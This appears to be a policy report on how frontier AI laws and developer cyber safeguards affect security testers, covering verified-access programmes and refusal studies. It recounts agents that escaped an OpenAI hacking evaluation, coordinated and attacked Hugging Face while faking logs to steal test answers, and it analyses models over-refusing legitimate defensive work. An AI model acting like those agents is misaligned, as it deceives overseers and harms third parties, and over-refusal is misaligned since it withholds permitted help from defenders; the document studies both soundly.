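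None of this shows that the laws leave penetration testers unaffected. The RAND exercises tested skills that penetration testers use at work, so developers have to examine those skills more closely as the evidence of danger improves.

### California's decision on the Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking skills run with reduced safeguards, and were apparently trying to steal the test's answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

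California did not require a report. At the hearing on 10 August, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's new portal had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He said the state was in contact with the company about the attack and acknowledged that the state's information had come from voluntary disclosures.

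Snow did not explain which condition the attack had failed to meet. Nobody was hurt, so it could not be reported as a loss of control causing death or injury. It might have counted as deception, since the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Wiener's office said in 2025 that a developer must report a model's lie about its controls if the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI thought this kind of condition would be the hardest to meet here. Mission Local adds that the reporting rules cover incidents outside an evaluation.

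The decision gives supporters evidence that the threshold is high. Hundreds of agents spent days breaking into a company that had not agreed to a test, and the state still did not require a report. It is hard to imagine the same office requiring one because a consultant's agent crashed a hospital server during a test the hospital had approved.

But the decision was about reporting after the event, not the assessment a developer makes before release. Even if OpenAI is right that it owed California no report, it could still conclude that a model able to break into Hugging Face needs tighter restrictions.

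Critics who think SB 53 is too weak can cite the same decision. Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious attack that caused less than a billion dollars in damage. The office that administers the reports told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is reasonable, but this incident was unusual, and Wiener's office had advertised the bill as requiring reports of "major cyber-attacks".

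Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The June 2024 version required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, or if technical controls failed critically, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The escape fits both descriptions, although OpenAI could have disputed that it increased the risk.

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, told Mission Local that the governor should not have vetoed SB 1047. He compared AI safety to national security, where officials plan their response before an attack. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that the bill would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to do more to prevent such incidents.

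In early September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote Illinois's law, called the attack a "warning shot" and asked the leading companies to agree to slow development and let outsiders check that they do (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Snow said California was still evaluating SB 53's thresholds. Guru raised the possibility of lowering the amount of training that brings a model under the law, because one of the models in Anthropic's own security incidents was not a frontier model.

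These proposals weaken supporters' reassurance to testers, which depends on the laws covering few companies and only enormous harms. Suppose California required a report whenever a model entered a computer system without permission, whatever the damage. A tester's agent that accidentally moved from a hospital's server into a supplier's could then trigger a report, giving the developer a new reason to restrict such agents. The lower the threshold, the more the law would need a definition like Connecticut's, which excludes work the system's owner has authorized.

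### Restrictions far below the threshold

The main objection to the supporters' case is that developers restrict a model's skills long before anyone could use them to cause a billion dollars of damage. Testimony at the August hearing supports this. Guru said her team measures what a model can do before release and also decides what it may do. John Lindsay of OpenAI said his company wanted to support incident response, patching and "human led vulnerability research", while blocking malware, exploitation and automated attacks. He later gave a proof of concept as an example of what to keep from bad actors.

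That line divides a tester's job. The programmer with the 64-character field could get help finding and fixing the flaw, but might need special approval before the model would write a script to demonstrate it, even though the damage at stake could be just one crashed program.

Neither witness attributed these rules to SB 53. Lindsay spent almost a decade defending British government systems and supported laws that require safety frameworks and risk assessments. Guru previously worked at the federal cybersecurity agency. Both now work for companies that the laws regulate, so they may be reluctant to complain about those laws in front of legislators. But they had a practical explanation for the restrictions: the models had become good at hacking.

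Wiener's letters, Gandhi's post and the 2025 endorsements of SB 53 do not address the objection. They came out before disclose.io published its version in August 2026, so the omission is little evidence of how the sponsors would reply. The sponsors could say that SB 53 lets a developer approve known testers instead of refusing everyone, and that a company worried about lawsuits and criminals would restrict exploits anyway.

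That reply seems right about why the restrictions began, but it is less convincing about whether they will last, because a company may keep a restriction for legal reasons after the original reason has weakened. In February 2026, Wiener himself said it was too soon to judge SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

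SB 53 may not produce the evidence needed to settle this. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to learn about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. Developers have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model's ability to attack hospitals, but they do not have to count the legitimate requests their models refuse. California could therefore learn almost nothing about how often models refuse to help the people protecting those hospitals.

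## The case for giving verified defenders wider access

Critics and supporters of the cyber trigger both accept that a developer can comply by approving known defenders instead of refusing everyone. A third group would make this the normal arrangement, keeping strong safeguards on the models anyone can use and offering approved security workers a model with fewer restrictions. The most visible advocates of verified access are AI developers and large technology companies, which also have products to sell.

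Security writer Bruce Schneier offers a reason to keep the public safeguards. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) argues that any doctor could poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare because their long training teaches them a moral code along with the skill. An AI model can give the ability to do harm to people who have had no training and belong to no profession. His argument also supports checking an applicant's record of responsible reporting as well as their identity.

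Developers add that they cannot yet separate good requests from bad ones precisely enough to open their strongest models to everyone. Anthropic concedes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knows, any other developer has safeguards robust enough for that. Developers can work around the problem by checking who is asking, and NIST's draft guidance had already suggested releasing models to verified organisations first.

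### How the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). In August it split the programme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, into two tiers, Blue and Red.

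Anthropic began blocking risky cyber requests in real time when it released its Opus 4.7 model on 16 April 2026 (AppSec Santa, 2026). Blocked users could apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic also gave about 50 organisations access to its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a separate programme, Project Glasswing. It merged the two programmes on 6 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

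OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how access changes a model's answers. In one example, a user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model refuses to write the exploit and offers a tool that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. For an approved user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

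The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. The model refuses even for an approved user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds the attack. The request, as OpenAI published it, names a target but doesn't mention permission to attack it. The account's approval substitutes for a contract authorizing the attack, which the model cannot see.

The table gives the rules in early December 2026, according to OpenAI's help page and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

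| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | What remains blocked or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults applying for themselves, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on some models for incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws and patches | The newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus special cyber models for advanced testing | Some safeguards remain, and GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
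| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development and attack tools | Tests of the most critical systems |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and extortion, as in every Anthropic tier |

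Individuals who apply to Anthropic for wider access describe their security work, must show government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Individual researchers also need a record of reporting vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers, and can supply a recent client reference or edited report. Every Red Team applicant must also attest that it has security controls, including background checks and company-controlled devices.

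OpenAI publishes less detail. It may ask about an organisation's identity, capabilities and planned work, and it considers the organisation's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Reviewers could apply that standard very differently.

Neither company describes routinely checking that testers have permission for each new target. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but this confirmation covers the team's procedure, which a careless or dishonest tester could ignore.

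A firm hired to test a hospital's systems needs further approval from Anthropic because the work is for a client. Its staff must run the model themselves and give the hospital only finished, reviewed results. OpenAI allows tests of other people's systems with explicit authorization, but forbids approved users from extending their access to customers. Its partner programme for customer work lets approved firms use its cyber models in their services (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*).

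Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for client work in about a week. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but it says high demand is slowing these reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Neither company's programme page gives the number of approvals or rejections, so outsiders cannot tell how hard it is to get access.

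Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a notice that a customer received in September, limited the looser safeguards to the uses described in the application and allowed Anthropic to withdraw them. Anthropic also requires approved users to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. Its records could therefore include details of a hospital's unrepaired security flaws, which the hospital's contract with its tester might forbid. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control.

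### The argument for moving faster

In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cisco, IBM and SAP. The companies argued that AI-enabled attacks would spread within months and that defenders had limited time to fix weaknesses first.

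The signatories asked governments to "expedite the expansion of trusted access programs", especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. They wanted hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get defensive AI and authorized testing through trusted security firms. They also asked AI companies to provide model access, funding, training and practical help.

AI companies run the programmes that governments are being asked to speed up, but governments could help by paying for access, confirming that an applicant really operates a water system, and helping to review applicants for the most sensitive tiers. This takes staff, and Crellin notes that the Trump administration had cut the US cybersecurity agency's workforce by about a third the year before. The letter does not ask legislators to change any frontier AI law.

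The failed attempts to use commercial models after the Hugging Face attack are a strong argument for approving defenders in advance. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a training course on testing AI systems, the safeguards reacted to the responders' logs, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Even a two-day review would be slow during an attack that lasted only a few days. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator also has to switch on access after approval, so responders at a hospital that applies in advance but forgets this step could still be blocked.

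Project Glasswing provides the largest figures on what defenders do with access. According to CNA, the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times higher because its survey covered only some partners.

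These numbers are impressive, but they come from the company that sells the model. They count flaws found, but finding a flaw makes a hospital safer only once someone repairs it. They also lack a comparison with what the same partners would have found using an ordinary model. The figures support giving defenders strong models more clearly than they support removing those models' safeguards.

Both developers have promised money for defence. OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence, starting with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Funding matters for a small water company, which may have nobody to run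 the model even if its application for access succeeds.

### What practitioners dislike about the programmes

In July 2026, TechCrunch interviewed security practitioners about the restrictions. According to its article, which OODA Loop excerpts in *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, vetted programmes and strict limits hinder legitimate defenders as well as researchers who specialise in attacks.

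According to rokosbas in *The Guardrails Catch The Wrong Hands*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said that a single request can serve both attack and defence. His example was asking a model to fix a piece of code, because the repair also reveals the flaw.

This is a good argument against judging requests by their wording, so it favours verified access, which judges the person instead. But it also shows a limit of these programmes, because both developers let unapproved users review and patch code, and an attacker can learn about flaws that way without applying for access. A developer could prevent this only by refusing ordinary programmers the help they need to write safe software.

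Mark Dowd, a vulnerability researcher, objected to AI companies deciding what is safe. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and the remedy it offers rejected applicants is to apply again. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the commercial concern that AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the most advanced tools.

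OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. In April, Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, argued for opening the programme to every level of government and said the company should not be among "the sole determinants of who gets access" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). However, OpenAI still reviews the applications, and its page offers no appeal to anyone outside the company.

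Letting a government decide who gets access might not satisfy Dowd, and researchers who find flaws in government systems would have reason to distrust its decisions. Published criteria and appeals to an outside body would address more of the objection. Anthropic's detailed list of evidence for testing firms is an improvement, but individuals get much less guidance on what record is good enough.

Chris Thompson complained to TechCrunch about inconsistent safeguards. Approval for wider access reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals for work their tier allows. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol, so a tester who switches to the newer model can lose help she previously had. A firm with a client deadline cannot plan its work around such an inconsistent tool.

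These interviews took place before the current tiers existed. In July, Anthropic's programme had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Under the rules OpenAI published in June, general approval did not automatically include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model it recommended for penetration testing. Some of what practitioners objected to has since changed, but the companies still decide who gets access.

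In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, another practitioner, compares the programmes to the checks that banks make on their customers. He writes that in both cases the company learns what a customer normally does, flags unusual behaviour, and examines risky customers more closely. He is unsure whether Anthropic does this for safety or to avoid blame for a breach. An important difference is that the law requires banks to make these checks and regulators supervise them, while AI developers wrote their own rules.

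A more basic problem is that an honest user can run an agent that misbehaves. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from "misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model pursues something its user did not intend. No criminal directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a hospital's approved tester starts an agent that strays into a laboratory company's network, verifying her identity will not have prevented it. OpenAI advises users to isolate their tests, define which systems are in scope, and let an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the agent takes them. Wider access will need such controls as well as better vetting.

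### Independent researchers and researchers outside the United States

Individuals can join both programmes, but only at the lowest level. The tier matters a great deal. The model available through Blue completed 2% of OpenAI's advanced attack requests, while the one available through Red completed 95%.

OpenAI has also become more restrictive, or at least clearer, about access for individuals. In August it described both the Red and Blue tiers as available to approved individuals. By the end of November it had closed Red to individual applications, though it said some individuals might have access as an exception. Blue does not reduce safeguards on the newest models for independent researchers. Anthropic does better here because its Defense tier includes its newest Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models.

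A researcher might study a copy of a program on her own laptop and report the flaws she finds. Anthropic's Defense tier covers confirming a flaw, which should include showing that a 300-character name crashes the program. Exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier, which she cannot apply for. It is unclear which tier covers refining that input until it runs a harmless command, which a software maker might want to see before treating the flaw as urgent.

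She could register a company, but that may not help immediately. With a recent CVE credit in the company's name, she could apply for Red Team Access as a testing firm. Without that or another accepted credential, she would need a second certified tester and a year of registration. Many people who find flaws in their spare time will not do this.

The developers' replies are mostly about future access. Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", and that individuals are limited to Defense Access "at this time". OpenAI expects to broaden access as its checks on users, targets and authorization improve. Neither gives a date for opening its higher tier to individuals. One likely reason for the delay is that a person working alone cannot easily offer the controls Anthropic requires from organisations, such as staff background checks and employer-managed devices.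 A developer could design equivalent controls for individuals, perhaps by providing a locked-down online workspace where they could test copies of software without reaching anyone else's systems.

Researchers outside the United States can apply to Anthropic with a passport or national identity card. But under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic considered factors including an organisation's legal environment, whether someone might divert the capabilities, and whether a government could compel access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible security concerns, but they could count against an honest researcher because of her country's laws, which she cannot change.

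Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest level, with the US government's help. A European company that tests power grids therefore needs a review involving a foreign government before it can use the least restricted model at home. The US government can also restrict access from outside the programme, as it did in June with export controls on two Anthropic models.

Anthropic replies that it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad, and there is some evidence for this. When it added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*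 notes that OpenAI's plan for expanding access to governments refers to the "US and its allies". These examples show that large foreign institutions can get access, but they give little indication of whether an independent researcher in a country that is not an American ally could.

### Whether frontier AI laws require or reward verified access

None of the American state measures that disclose.io examined specifies who may use a model, so none requires a verified access programme. Those laws and the European code all allow such a programme but do not reward it. A developer can comply just as well by refusing every defender, which also saves the cost of checking applications.

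New York's penalties could discourage a developer from making detailed promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework to verify and monitor every user who gets exploit code. If it then approves someone without those checks, it has broken its framework. A company that promises only to refuse exploit requests has fewer procedures to get wrong. This is an inference from how the law works, and no developer has publicly given it as a reason to limit access.

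Enforcing frameworks also does little for a defender whom a developer rejects unfairly, because a regulator cannot enforce a promise of fair access that the developer has not made. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's framework governs how capable a model is but leaves open who gets to use it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company "may offer" access programmes.

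The RAISE Act exempts universities only from developers' duties, so the exemption does not give their researchers wider access to models. A professor who uses Claude to study a security flaw never had those duties. Independent researchers are not exempt, but they lose almost nothing, because they cannot afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover.

A university does help its researchers in a different way, because Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations and only organisations can seek the higher tiers. A university laboratory might still struggle to show that it is a red team whose core work is offensive. The advantage comes from Anthropic's rules, so it would remain if New York repealed the exemption.

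Two more New York bills could bring access into the law. S 10373 would require large developers to hire outside verifiers, whom the state would accredit from 2029, and S 10456 would let a regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks after consulting researchers. Both were in a Senate committee in August. disclose.io wants that consultation to include independent researchers, and worries that accreditation could become the only route to model access. As written, the bills are about checking developers, but a regulator with power over frameworks could ask each developer to publish its criteria for approving defenders, its waiting times and how many people it turns down.

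## Evidence on refusals and on whether the law causes them

The most detailed count of AI models refusing defenders' requests comes from a student competition. It is useful evidence that safeguards block legitimate work, but it cannot show that SB 53, the RAISE Act or the final European code made the problem worse, because the models it covers were released before any of them existed.

### Refusals at a student defence competition

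At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges in which a user at the competition asked an AI model for help. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

The study covered three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. A response counted as a refusal if the model said no, deflected the question (by recommending a professional, for example), or gave only vague advice. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary on Scale's website, describes the 12.2% total as outright refusals, but the paper's figure includes all three kinds of response.

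| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack-related words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
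| With a claim of authorization, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |

The models refused requests with attack-related words 2.7 times as often as other requests, but they were probably not just reacting to single words. The researchers trained software to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.57 using only whether a request contained attack-related words or a claim of authorization, and 0.83 using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning. A defender who deletes the word "exploit" may therefore still get a refusal, because the request as a whole resembles an attack.

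More surprisingly, models refused more often when users claimed to have permission. When the researchers removed such claims from requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one example, a user training students for a competition asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, but gave an outline once the request mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" instead of a competition try-out. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat claims of permission as a warning sign because attackers often make false ones.

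This result needs replication. The paper describes rewriting requests that the models had refused. If the researchers retested only those requests, some of the improvement could be chance, because a model can answer the same request differently on a second try. The newer models that the attacker in Addis Ababa used also seem to have behaved differently, since they answered him after he repeated that he had permission.

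How the researchers counted refusals is a bigger problem for the breakdown by task. Their software flagged any response that contained certain phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous". If a model told a student to switch off a service because it could be used for break-ins, the software would have recorded a refusal. This may explain why system hardening had the highest refusal rate, even though the software had sorted requests that mentioned malware, exploits or incidents into other categories.

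Three of the researchers also checked 200 responses by hand. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%, so the paper calls its rates upper bounds. That doesn't follow for the overall rate, because the software flagged only 12% of the full set, so the sample must have contained far more flagged responses than a random sample would.

The published agreement rate of 80% implies that the software wrongly flagged 35 of the 100 responses it called refusals and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. If it made errors at the same rates in the full set, about 102 of the 291 responses it called refusals were false alarms, and it missed about 105 real refusals. These errors nearly cancel out, so the refusal rate stays close to 12%. The estimate of missed refusals is based on only five cases, but they are enough to make the upper bound doubtful.

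Some of the groups are also very small. The published percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained attack-related words and that about ten of those also claimed authorization. The paper's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both, is therefore based on about five refusals.

The study is good evidence that these three models refused roughly one in eight requests from people doing legitimate work. It is much weaker evidence about which tasks are most affected, and it provides little evidence about models released two years later.

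### Other measurements of false refusals

*PurpCode* (2025), which describes a way to train models to write safer code, tested models on requests that researchers had written to sound suspicious. The test used 750 harmless requests that resembled malicious hacking and 589 short coding requests built around security terms. The researchers' own model answered more than 90% of the requests appropriately, while OpenAI's o4-mini and the Qwen3 models refused more often. For the 750 requests, the researchers used an AI judge instead of the usual phrase-matching software, which was less accurate. This avoids that weakness of Scale's study, but invented requests may not resemble what defenders ask during an attack.

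Ordinary programming almost never leads to a refusal. *SkillShield* (2026) tested 731 everyday software tasks on six models. The models refused none of the tasks on safety grounds with any of five existing defences against attacks.

*SkillShield* also tested its own defence, which adds written security rules to a model's instructions. Rules that mostly named specific dangerous commands caused refusals in 0.11 to 0.14% of tasks on average. Broader rules, derived from records of past failures, sometimes caused far more. One set made a Qwen3 model refuse 16.3% of the tasks, compared with 0.27% under the narrower rules, because harmless tasks shared some general features that the broad rules described. A developer that blocks anything resembling an attack can expect even more of these mistakes with security work, which resembles attacks much more closely than those tasks did.

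The rate of false refusals depends heavily on the task, the model and the safeguards around it, so these results can't be combined into a single figure. Neither Scale's study nor *PurpCode* tested the real-time blocking that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. For the newest models, most of the evidence comes from people who encountered refusals at work.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a restricted public version of Mythos. A day later, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported complaints from security professionals. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, said it treated a request for secure code as security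 work. Another researcher could not get it to review code.

These complaints came on the first day, from people annoyed enough to speak up, and nobody counted how many similar requests succeeded. Fable passed blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so users could still get a response. Suiche himself found the strictness understandable and thought it was better to start with tight safeguards and relax them later.

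However, Anthropic's own description of Fable 5's safeguards makes the complaints more credible. It divides security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, copying stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
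| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though mistakes happen |

Anthropic says it also set a "safety margin", which blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing this would stop more legitimate users.

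A penetration tester whom Fable 5 refuses needs Anthropic to change its policy or approve her for wider access, because the refusal is deliberate. If Fable 5 refuses to help a programmer with secure code, that is a mistake by Anthropic's own standard, and better classifiers could fix it.

### What happened to Hugging Face's responders

The refusals at Hugging Face in July 2026 are better documented. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine after the break-in. They wanted AI agents to work out the order of events, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

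Hugging Face later said that the commercial models it had tried first were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so Fable's refusals appear to have been mistakes.

Hugging Face's experience is compatible with the 0% refusal rate for log analysis in Scale's study, because Scale's software put a request under log analysis only if it matched none of the seven other categories, including malware, incidents and passwords. The software would probably have classed much of Hugging Face's work as malware analysis or incident response, where the students met many more refusals.

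The responders instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and it advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Others drew stronger conclusions. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead AI official, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said that defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he benefits when defenders choose them.

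Sacks's argument holds for reading logs, which GLM-5.2 was able to do. It is much weaker for difficult exploits, where the best closed models far outperformed Kimi K3 in the government tests.

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, calls the burden that refusals place on security teams a "safety penalty". When a model refuses to unscramble malware or explain an exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand, perhaps while the attacker is still in the network. Talos says the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response, which is plausible, although Hugging Face's own disclosure mentions no delay.

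Talos points out that Hugging Face could change models quickly because hosting them is its business. Another security team might wait months for processors and then need specialists to run them. It could rent hosting for a model of its choice, but providers may have too little dedicated capacity. It could also keep using a commercial model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller one of its own, but it would then have to maintain two systems.

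The article is an opinion piece and gives no refusal rates, but it advises security teams to measure their own. Published rates from several teams would show much more about the 2026 models than a collection of complaints.

### Comparing the dates of safeguards and laws

The models in Scale's study date from 2024, so their refusals came before the laws. Claude refused about three times as often as Llama when neither developer yet had duties under these laws, so company policy and training alone can make a large difference to refusal rates.

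The strictest safeguards came after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic began blocking risky cyber requests in real time in April and widened its safety margin for Fable 5 in June. This timing is consistent with the law causing the changes, but Anthropic's models were also becoming much better at hacking. SB 53's cyber provision stayed the same while the safeguards became stricter, so the law alone cannot explain why Anthropic treated Fable 5 more cautiously than earlier models.

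The law may still have contributed to the refusals. Under SB 53's risk assessments, a more capable model brings more legal pressure as well as more danger, and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish the effects of the two.

The federal government also pressured developers directly, separately from the state laws. According to Forlini, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards. The administration had also acted against two Anthropic models after reports of a way around Fable's safeguards. This pressure gave those developers a more immediate reason to tighten their safeguards than SB 53 did. But some of the strictness predates the action against Anthropic, since the first complaints about Fable 5 came within a day of its release.

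Events since then partly test disclose.io's claim that the laws give developers a reason never to loosen their filters. During 2026, with SB 53 in force, OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded the programmes that give approved defenders fewer refusals, so the law did not prevent all loosening. But a company can easily defend such programmes to a regulator by pointing to its checks. Whether developers relax safeguards for everyone would be a stronger test of the claim.

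A better study would send the same authorized requests to successive models from before and after January 2026, and compare developers covered by the laws with similar ones that are not. It would also need to account for each model's hacking ability. Comparing states would help less, since a developer that uses the same filters everywhere would refuse testers in Texas as often as testers in California.

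### What developers' frameworks show

If the laws are changing how developers handle cyber requests, the developers' published safety frameworks should show some sign of it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and presented it as the document the law requires. The framework covers cyber offence as well as weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed since 2023, and it kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

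This suggests that the law mostly codified what Anthropic was already doing. However, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It was referring to transparency practices, not refusals, but the same pressure would apply to any promise in a framework to block exploit requests. disclose.io fears this effect and Anthropic welcomes it, so they disagree more about whether the result is good than about how the law works.

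Anthropic's announcement presents cyber offence only as a risk to manage and doesn't mention authorized research. Its description of Fable 5's safeguards does address authorization, explaining that the company blocks penetration testing because the work imitates real attacks and because it cannot yet limit access to people it trusts. Anthropic doesn't cite any frontier AI law as a reason. If it had felt that the law required the block, it would have had little reason to hide that from angry customers.

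On 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) announced a new framework explaining how its practices fit the new legal requirements. The company said its existing Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. If OpenAI's limits on cyber requests come from that older framework, they would probably remain after a repeal of SB 53.

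OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European code. A company that writes one set of rules for both might apply the code's broader definition of cyber harm everywhere, in which case California's narrower wording would do little to help a security tester in Los Angeles.

The European code has visibly influenced at least one developer's safety framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has posted a marked-up copy of the framework. The main risks it lists are the same four that the code requires signatories to assess. This match shows that the code affects how developers organise their documents, but it does not show that the code changes what their models refuse.

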